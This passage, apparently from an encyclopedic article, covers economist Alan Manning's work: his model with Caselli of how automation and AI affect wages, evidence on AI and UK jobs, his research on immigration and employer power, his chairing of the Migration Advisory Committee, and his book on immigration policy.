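| Old technology | 25 | 5.00 | 0.100 | 2.50 | 50% |
| New technology, same capital | 25 | 5.52 | 0.132 | 2.21 | 40% |
| New technology, capital adjusted | about 50 | 8.41 | 0.100 | 3.37 | 40% |

Wages fall at first, even though output has risen. Capital now earns 0.132 but still costs 0.1, so firms keep investing until the return falls back to 0.1. By then the wage is 35% above its original level, although labour receives a smaller share of the larger output. The theory does not predict how long this takes. If the capital took twenty years to build, an older worker might experience only the initial fall in wages.

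In a model with many products and types of worker, Caselli and Manning find that new technology must raise the real wage of at least one type of worker. It raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show them becoming cheaper. Finally, if people can move freely between occupations in the long run, every type of worker gains, because pay differences between occupations stay fixed and all wages rise together.

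The guarantee that someone gains is weak, since the winners may be few and some workers' skills may lose all their value. Free movement between occupations is a strong assumption, at least for a 50-year-old machine setter. Manning supports it with evidence that employment in American occupations grew and shrank greatly between 1980 and 2012 while their relative pay hardly moved. If employment grew 10% more in one occupation than in another, pay grew at most about 0.5% more.

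The central result was older than its authors knew. *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, traced it to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and the study of decision-making. Simon asked why workers should fare better than horses did when engines arrived, and argued that if the interest rate stays constant, better technology can only raise wages.

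### When wages can fall

The result may not hold if any of these assumptions is wrong. If production depends on something else in fixed supply, such as a rare mineral needed to make robots, the gains may go to whoever owns it. Wages can also fall if technology weakens competition and lets firms raise prices further above cost. Employers' power over pay, the subject of Manning's earlier work, is a related reason workers may not share the gains.

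A higher cost of capital has the same effect. In the example above, if the yearly cost of a unit of capital rose from 0.10 to more than about 0.122, the wage would settle below its original 2.50. Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason why new technology should raise interest rates. Benjamin Moll disagreed in a comment on the Digitopoly post. He was working with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo on a model in which savers supply more capital only for a higher return, and in that model the result does not hold.

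Caselli and Manning themselves stated the most important exception for AI. If robots become identical to people, or better, labour is no longer a fixed factor, because firms can build more of it. In their long-run comparison, wages then fall to zero, but so do all prices. They called this "total abundance" and noted that an economy could not reach it at once, so understanding the transition would need a different model.

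Other economists have since studied similar cases. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages then approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, so if a computer can do an accountant's job for £5 an hour, an accountant cannot expect to earn much more. Labour's share of national income approaches zero, but wages need not, since the share can vanish simply because total output keeps growing. Not everyone loses their job, either. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo thinks much human work may never be automated because it matters too little for growth to be worth the computing power.

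*Robot Arithmetic* is more optimistic because it compares economies in which people are still scarce. Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist, pointed out in 2017 that optimism about automation relies on there being many tasks that machines cannot do. Caselli and Manning do not assume any particular list of such tasks, but they do assume that people remain necessary somewhere in production, which is in doubt if AI can do nearly everything.

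Two models from 2026 describe less extreme outcomes. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI that substitutes perfectly for labour lowers the wage if the stock of other capital is fixed. This resembles the middle row of the table, before investment catches up. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* divides workers into those whom AI can replace and those whose work complements it, and finds that better AI widens the pay gap between them. Caselli and Manning's results also allow for a wider gap, unless the replaceable workers can retrain for the other group's jobs.

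### Manning's forecasts and the evidence since

Asked for a number in Robohub's interview *The Robot Economy* (27 September 2016), Manning said that "the impact of new technology on jobs is zero", meaning that the proportion of people in work would stay the same. He expected some occupations to shrink, but he thought that cheaper production would lower prices and that consumers would spend the savings on other things, creating jobs mostly in existing occupations. He opposed a tax on automation and preferred to tax high-paid workers and pass the money to low-paid ones. He also warned that aggressive protection of intellectual property would limit the use of robots and reduce competition.

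Evidence on industrial robots gave this view some support. In Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment* (2015), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels reported that robots raised productivity and wages across 14 industries in 17 developed countries between 1993 and 2007. Robots did not significantly change total hours worked, though they may have threatened low- and middle-skilled workers.

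In *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, a 2018 talk at the Bank of England, Manning tested the best-known forecasts of automation. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated how likely computers were to take over each of about 700 occupations, and put 47% of American jobs at high risk. Manning compared their probabilities with changes in American employment between 2012 and 2017. Riskier occupations did grow more slowly, but the probabilities explained only 1.6% of the variation in growth. They explained 6.9% of it for 2000 to 2011, before Frey and Osborne made their estimates. This did not surprise Manning, because the estimates used the same kinds of information about tasks that economists had used to explain earlier changes. Pay had risen very slightly faster in the riskier occupations.

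Five years was a short time to test forecasts for the next decade or two, and Manning accepted that change might speed up. He complained more broadly that nearly all research looked at the jobs directly affected and ignored the jobs created when consumers spent the money they saved. He was more worried about weak competition, poor skills and regional inequality, and thought the remedies were much the same whether or not technology was to blame.

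Manning is not known to have commented publicly on generative AI from 2023 to 2026, so it is unclear whether he would still give the same number.

About 75% of Britons aged 16 to 64 were in work in 2025, much the same as in 2016 and roughly what Manning had predicted. But hiring has weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI. In *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), Golo Henseke and colleagues estimated that job postings in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5% lower than if hiring had followed its pattern before ChatGPT. They thought AI might already be displacing more work than it created. Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, cites this and other studies that found vacancies and employment falling faster in exposed occupations, especially in junior positions.

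Manning's 2018 complaint also applies to these studies. Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations shows where AI reduces hiring, but it misses any jobs that lower prices create elsewhere. The findings are bad news for young people seeking office work, but they do not yet contradict a forecast about total employment. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in Chicago Booth Review in November 2026, suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

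Manning's optimism depends on rising wages as well as stable employment. In *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth*, Hale (2026) reported research suggesting that AI may be slowing US pay growth even if it is not reducing employment. A temporary slowdown would be consistent with *Robot Arithmetic*, in which wages can fall until investment catches up, but a lasting fall in average pay would mean that at least one of the paper's assumptions did not hold.

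## Immigration research and government advice, from 2015

Manning had studied immigration for about ten years before he began advising ministers on it.

### Whose wages immigration lowers

Most studies of Britain had found that immigration had no significant effect on the pay of people born there. Manacorda, Manning and Wadsworth (2012) found this puzzling in *The impact of immigration on the structure of male wages*. Graduates' pay falls relative to other people's when the number of British-born graduates grows, so graduates who arrive from abroad ought to have the same effect.

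A possible explanation is that employers do not treat an immigrant and a native of the same age and education as interchangeable. Extra immigrants then compete mainly with other immigrants. Let $M$ and $N$ be the numbers of immigrants and natives in such a group, and $w_M$ and $w_N$ their wages. The standard way to write the idea is

$$\ln\frac{w_M}{w_N} = a - \frac{1}{\sigma}\ln\frac{M}{N},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily employers can replace one with the other. If the two are interchangeable, $\sigma$ is infinite and their relative pay does not depend on their numbers. If $\sigma$ were 8, a 10% rise in the ratio of immigrants to natives would lower immigrants' relative pay by about 1.2%.

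Using data on men in Britain from the mid-1970s to the mid-2000s, they found that immigrants' pay fell relative to natives' as the number of immigrants grew. Immigration had mainly lowered the wages of immigrants already in Britain, with little visible effect on natives. Recent arrivals were affected most, while immigrants who had stayed longer competed more directly with natives.

Christian Dustmann and Ian Preston pointed out in the same journal that new immigrants often take jobs below their qualifications. A Polish engineer who washes dishes in London competes with kitchen staff, so comparing the engineer's pay with a British engineer's can give a misleading value of $\sigma$.

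### The committee's remit

Manning joined the Migration Advisory Committee (MAC) in March 2015. The Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, then chose him to succeed David Metcalf as chair for three years, according to the government's notice *Professor Alan Manning appointed as chair of the Migration Advisory Committee* (2016). He took over in October 2016. The chair was paid about £40,000 a year for two days' work a week, according to the committee's *Annual Accounts 2018-19* (2020). About 12 civil servants supported the committee.

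The Home Office sets the committee's questions, the committee publishes its answers, and ministers decide what to do. The committee could not easily take up a question that ministers had not asked, but Manning defended its independence. "We are not civil servants", he told MPs on 18 April 2018, and he said he would be reluctant to produce rushed advice for the Brexit negotiations, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018).

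The committee judged policies by the total welfare of people already living in Britain. Manning acknowledged that migrants often gain the most from migration, but this test excluded their gains. Someone who counted those gains could accept all the committee's evidence and still want a more open policy.

### European workers after Brexit

In July 2017 Rudd asked the MAC how migration from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) had affected Britain, and how to design a post-Brexit immigration system. Under free movement, any EU citizen could come to Britain to work. Arrivals grew quickly after 2004, when several much poorer countries joined the EU. People born in the area outside the UK and Ireland made up about 1.5% of the population in 2004 and 5.1% in 2017.

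The Migration Advisory Committee's *EEA migration in the UK* (2018) updated two earlier studies that compared regions with more and fewer immigrants. Immigrants tend to go where jobs are plentiful, which can hide any harm they do to local workers. The method therefore relies on differences in immigration that stem from where immigrants lived in 1991.

The basic version of the committee's analysis implied that EU immigration between 1997 and 2017 had cut the hourly pay of UK-born workers by about 5% a tenth of the way up the pay distribution, and raised it by about 3.5% nine-tenths of the way up. Real pay at those two points grew by 49% and 35% over the same years. But when the committee allowed each region to follow its own trend, it found no clear effect near the bottom and a loss near the top. The employment results were just as sensitive to the method used. The committee concluded that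 the effects were probably small, and that low-skilled workers may have lost a little while high-skilled workers gained.

The evidence on public finances was stronger. European migrants as a group paid more in tax than they received in benefits and services, but this depended heavily on earnings. A household broke even at an income of roughly £30,000.

The committee assumed that Britain would set its immigration policy outside any deal with the EU. On that assumption, it recommended the same rules for Europeans as for other migrants, and easier entry for skilled workers than for low-skilled ones. It also recommended abolishing the annual cap of 20,700 on the main skilled-work visa and opening that visa to medium-skilled jobs, roughly those that need A-levels.

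The committee wanted to keep the minimum salary at £30,000, with £20,800 for new entrants, even though only about 40% of existing medium-skilled jobs paid enough to qualify. Employers short of staff could then recruit abroad, but only at pay that put upward pressure on wages in the sector.

The committee saw no need for a general visa for low-skilled work. It considered seasonal farming a possible exception, since 99% of the workforce came from the EU, but said farmers should pay a higher minimum wage in return. If ministers insisted on a broader scheme, the committee preferred to expand the youth mobility scheme, which lets people aged 18 to 30 from certain countries work in any job for up to two years. They can leave a bad employer more easily than workers whose visas tie them to one employer or industry. Manning's research on monopsony had been about the power employers have when workers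 cannot easily leave. The committee also wanted to make it easier for skilled migrants to change jobs.

The proposals drew criticism from both sides. The British Chambers of Commerce called them disastrous for business. Migration Watch UK complained in *Our response to Migration Advisory Committee (MAC) report on EEA migration* (2018) that they would weaken control by admitting medium-skilled workers from all over the world.

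### MPs' objections

Manning defended the report before the Home Affairs Committee on 9 October 2018 (*Oral evidence*, 2018). Yvette Cooper, the chair, asked why he had proposed such large changes if migration's effects were small. He replied that the changes were smaller than newspapers had suggested, because they restricted future arrivals and did not affect people already in Britain.

Cooper also asked why the committee had not studied compromises that might have secured a better trade deal, such as an "emergency brake" on numbers. Manning said the committee could not know what the EU would offer in return. He accepted that a worse trade deal would probably cost more than his recommendations could gain. Her criticism was fair, since the report left ministers without a worked-out option for their negotiation with the EU.

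Another MP, Stuart McDonald, thought the same research could have supported keeping free movement. Manning answered that low-skilled migration had brought residents few benefits beyond slightly cheaper goods, and that its effect on the public finances had probably been negative. He added that employers would still find low-skilled migrants who had come as refugees or to join family.

He added that low-paid migrants made Britain a slightly lower-wage economy. This is a weak argument by the committee's own test, because a low-paid newcomer can bring down the average without reducing any resident's pay. Cooper also challenged the fiscal argument. By the report's figures, a single person without children broke even at £10,000 a year, but a working couple with two children needed £45,000. Manning replied that a visa leading to settlement has to allow for families. A temporary scheme for young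 single people could cover its fiscal costs even at the minimum wage.

His most distinctive argument was that filling a labour shortage with immigrants creates shortages elsewhere. A restaurant that cannot find a cook can hire an immigrant, but the new cook also spends money on rent, food and haircuts, which creates demand for other workers. Immigration is therefore "just shuffling the shortage around". By the same reasoning, fewer immigrants need not mean more shortages overall. He pointed to Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, which he said had received fewer low-skilled migrants without terrible shortages.

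The argument works better for the whole economy than for a single occupation. Britain can soon train more lorry drivers, for example, but it may need to recruit surgeons abroad. Manning had recognised this difference at the April hearing, when he said that it takes eight to ten weeks to get a lorry driver's licence but eight to ten years to get up to speed in some jobs.

Social care was the hardest case. Manning said that care homes struggled to recruit because they paid too little, and that migrants would leave for the same reason as other care workers. Canada had tried a special visa for live-in carers, and little more than 10% of those who came on it were still in care work ten years later. Cooper objected that his solution depended on money that nobody expected the government to provide.

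Ministers later tried the alternative, letting care homes recruit abroad on a skilled-work visa from 2022. Large numbers of workers arrived and vacancies fell, as Cooper's side of the argument would have predicted, but care workers were still badly paid. Many of the new workers were exploited by the employers their visas depended on, and the government ended new recruitment from abroad in July 2025.

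### International students

The Migration Advisory Committee published a second report that September, *Impact of international students in the UK* (2018). The committee did not doubt that international students benefited the country. They brought in an estimated £17.6 billion of export income in 2015, and their fees subsidised research and the teaching of British students. The committee wanted no limit on their numbers.

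Universities also wanted the government to stop counting students in its target for net migration, the number of people who arrive minus the number who leave. Manning thought this would make little difference to the figure because most students go home, and their departures cancel out their arrivals. If the target gave the impression that Britain did not want students, he blamed the target itself.

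The main dispute was about work after graduation. Britain had closed its post-study work visa in 2012, and the number of students who extended their stay to work fell from over 45,000 a year to about 6,000. The committee recommended a year's stay for people who finished a PhD and six months for those with a master's degree. It also recommended giving graduates two years to apply from abroad for a skilled-work visa on easier terms.

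It rejected a separate post-study work visa, partly because some graduates who had stayed in Britain earned surprisingly little. Manning also feared that people would enrol on short master's courses mainly for the right to work, turning post-study work into "a pre-work study regime". He admitted that the earnings evidence could be stronger, and said that the advice might change after a proper evaluation.

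In *The UK tax revenues from international students* (2019), the higher education think tank HEPI called the committee's use of evidence selective. Ministers at first followed the advice. Their White Paper of December 2018 offered longer stays after graduation but no dedicated visa, as Research Professional News reported. Boris Johnson's government reversed that decision in September 2019, and since July 2021 most graduates have been able to stay and work for two years.

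### Salary thresholds and points

Ministers were less sure about the £30,000 minimum. In June 2019 they asked the MAC to review it, and in September they added a question about an "Australian-style" points system, which Johnson had promised. Manning agreed to stay on until January 2020 to finish the work, according to the government's notice *Migration Advisory Committee chair extension*.

The Migration Advisory Committee's *A Points-Based System and Salary Thresholds for Immigration* (2020) recommended a general minimum salary of £25,600. The committee calculated this with the same rule as the previous minimum, which was the salary that three-quarters of eligible jobs exceeded, but applied it to a list that had grown from mostly graduate work to include medium-skilled jobs. New entrants would need only £17,920, and most teachers and NHS staff would be exempt from the general minimum, as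 the Migration Observatory's *MAC report on salary thresholds and the 'Australian-style points-based system'* (2020) explained. Business groups had wanted £20,000 or no minimum, according to Relocate Magazine's *UK should keep migrant salary threshold, says advisory report* (2020). The committee kept higher minimums for better-paid occupations so that an employer could not hire an engineer from abroad on a technician's salary.

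A points system awards applicants points for attributes such as qualifications, age or language skills, and admits those who score enough. The committee saw no use for one when the applicant already had a suitable job offer, because a salary offer is a better guide to a person's skills than a CV. It recommended points for people without a job offer. Lewis Silkin's *MAC publishes recommendations for future UK immigration system* (2020) reported that the committee expected population and total output to be lower than under free movement, and output per person to be perhaps very slightly higher.

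In February 2020 the government announced the immigration system that took effect in January 2021. It also dropped a plan, described by Kierans and Walsh of Oxford's Migration Observatory, for temporary visas of one to two years open to workers in the lowest-paid jobs.

| Subject | The MAC's advice | What ministers did |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on skilled-work visas | Abolish it | Suspended it |
| Medium-skilled jobs | Admit them | Admitted them |
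| General minimum salary | £30,000 in 2018, £25,600 in 2020 | Chose £25,600, or £20,480 for some applicants |
| Low-paid work | No general visa | Planned a temporary visa, then dropped it |
| Points for people with a job offer | Not needed | Introduced them |
| Separate post-study work visa | No | Agreed in 2018, introduced one in 2021 |

Most of the points were compulsory. Every applicant needed adequate English and an offer of a sufficiently skilled job, so the system was closer to the committee's proposal than its name suggests. Later governments undid much of it. By July 2025 the general minimum salary was £41,700 and most medium-skilled jobs no longer qualified.

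### How immigration can strengthen employers

Manning returned to immigrants' effect on natives' pay with Michael Amior, an economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In a competitive market with plentiful capital, immigration with an unchanged mix of skills must raise natives' average wage in the long run. The reasoning resembles that of *Robot Arithmetic*. *Monopsony and the Wage Effects of Migration* (Amior and Manning, 2020) shows that this result can fail if employers have power over pay.

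Employers may have more of this power over immigrants, who often know of fewer employers, speak the language less well or hold a visa that makes it hard to change jobs. Suppose each worker adds £18 an hour to a firm's revenue, and the labour supply elasticity to the firm is 5 for natives and 2 for immigrants. If the firm could set separate wages, it would pay natives £15 an hour and immigrants £12, and more immigration would not change either wage.

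In practice, firms find it hard to pay people differently for the same work. A firm that pays a single wage sets it according to the average elasticity of its whole workforce.

| Immigrants' share of the firm's workforce | Average elasticity | Wage for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | £15.00 |
| 20% | 4.4 | £14.67 |
| 40% | 3.8 | £14.25 |

Natives are as productive and as willing to change jobs as before, but the firm pays them less because a wage cut now drives away fewer of its workers overall.

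To test this, Amior and Manning divided American workers into groups by education and experience. In the competitive model, a group's wages depend on its total labour supply, allowing for differences between natives and immigrants. For a given total, the immigrant share should make no further difference. But they found that a rise of one percentage point in a group's immigrant share let firms mark down natives' wages by at least an extra 0.4% to 0.6%. The effect came mostly from undocumented immigrants, who have the least freedom to change jobs.

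Their estimates imply that immigration raises natives' total income, including profits, but that native workers lose overall and firm owners gain. They do not conclude that governments should admit fewer people. Minimum wages, or legal status for undocumented workers, would reduce employers' power directly. Restrictions meant to deter immigrants, such as limits on permanent residence, could make native workers worse off by leaving immigrants more dependent on their employers.

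The evidence for larger markdowns is indirect, since Amior and Manning infer them from the failure of the competitive model. They tried other explanations, such as different assumptions about technology, and found none that fitted. The size of the effect may differ in Britain, which has a high minimum wage and probably a smaller share of undocumented workers.

### *Why Immigration Policy Is Hard*

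Manning drew on his research and his years at the MAC in *Why Immigration Policy Is Hard*, which Polity published in November 2025. He writes that he got into immigration policy "by mistake", after a colleague persuaded him to join the committee. He left when the government did not renew his contract. He asks "Was I sacked?" in a passage that Mares (2026) quotes in *Rough justice*, a review for the Australian magazine Inside Story.

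The book's central idea is the "infernal circle". Far more people want to move to rich countries than those countries will let in. Governments impose controls, some migrants find ways around them, and residents who fear a loss of control demand tougher rules, which people again try to evade. Student visas are one of his examples. Some people use them in ways governments did not intend, a scandal follows and ministers tighten the rules. Universities then lose students and lobby for looser rules, and a few years later there is another scandal.

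Manning thinks that both sides of the debate misuse statistics. A German report celebrated that people from migrant backgrounds made up 22% of start-up founders, although they were 24% of the population. The *Daily Mail* reported that foreigners were accused of a quarter of crimes in London, where they were 26% of residents. Neither figure shows that immigrants differ from anyone else. He also doubts that immigration can do much about ageing populations in the long run, because immigrants grow old too.

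He is firmest about low-paid work. He argues that low pay and exploitation are "a feature, not a bug" of visas that tie workers to one employer, because some industries could not survive without them. He thinks an industry with a shortage of workers should improve pay and conditions, and should probably shrink if it cannot afford to. He suggests that the "absolute outer limit" for sustained net migration might be 1% of the population a year. In Britain that would be about 690,000 people, which net migration exceeded in 2022 and 2023. He does not want governments to aim for a fixed number every year, because trying to meet it can produce booms and busts.

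Mares recommends the book but thinks its account of the circle is simplified, because governments also create new visas to solve unrelated problems. Australia, for example, expanded graduates' work rights in 2013 to help its universities recruit. Mares's main reservation concerns farming and meat processing. If these industries paid enough to attract Australians, they would have to raise prices, and unless the government kept out cheaper imports, those imports would undercut them. Manning expects such firms to become more productive or close. That may be sound economics, but Mares doubts voters in farming districts would accept it.

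Jonathan Portes, an economist at King's College London, favours a more open policy. In written evidence to the Home Affairs Committee in 2026, which was not a reply to Manning, he argued that work migration should be more than a temporary response to shortages. Skilled recruits from abroad can help a firm expand, which may give it more reason to train junior staff in Britain. He found little evidence that restrictions by themselves lead to more training or higher wages, and wanted lower salary thresholds for some jobs. He reported that people who came from outside the EU between 2021 and 2023 were already earning more than the national average.

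Manning and Portes disagree less than this suggests. Portes's case rests mainly on skilled workers with medium or high wages, whom Manning also wants to admit, and both want migrants to be able to change employers. They differ most clearly over what happens when an employer can no longer recruit abroad. Manning expects higher pay, better machinery or a smaller industry, and considers all three acceptable. Portes counts the lost output and tax revenue as a cost, and wants the government to show that restrictions bring enough training or better jobs to justify it.
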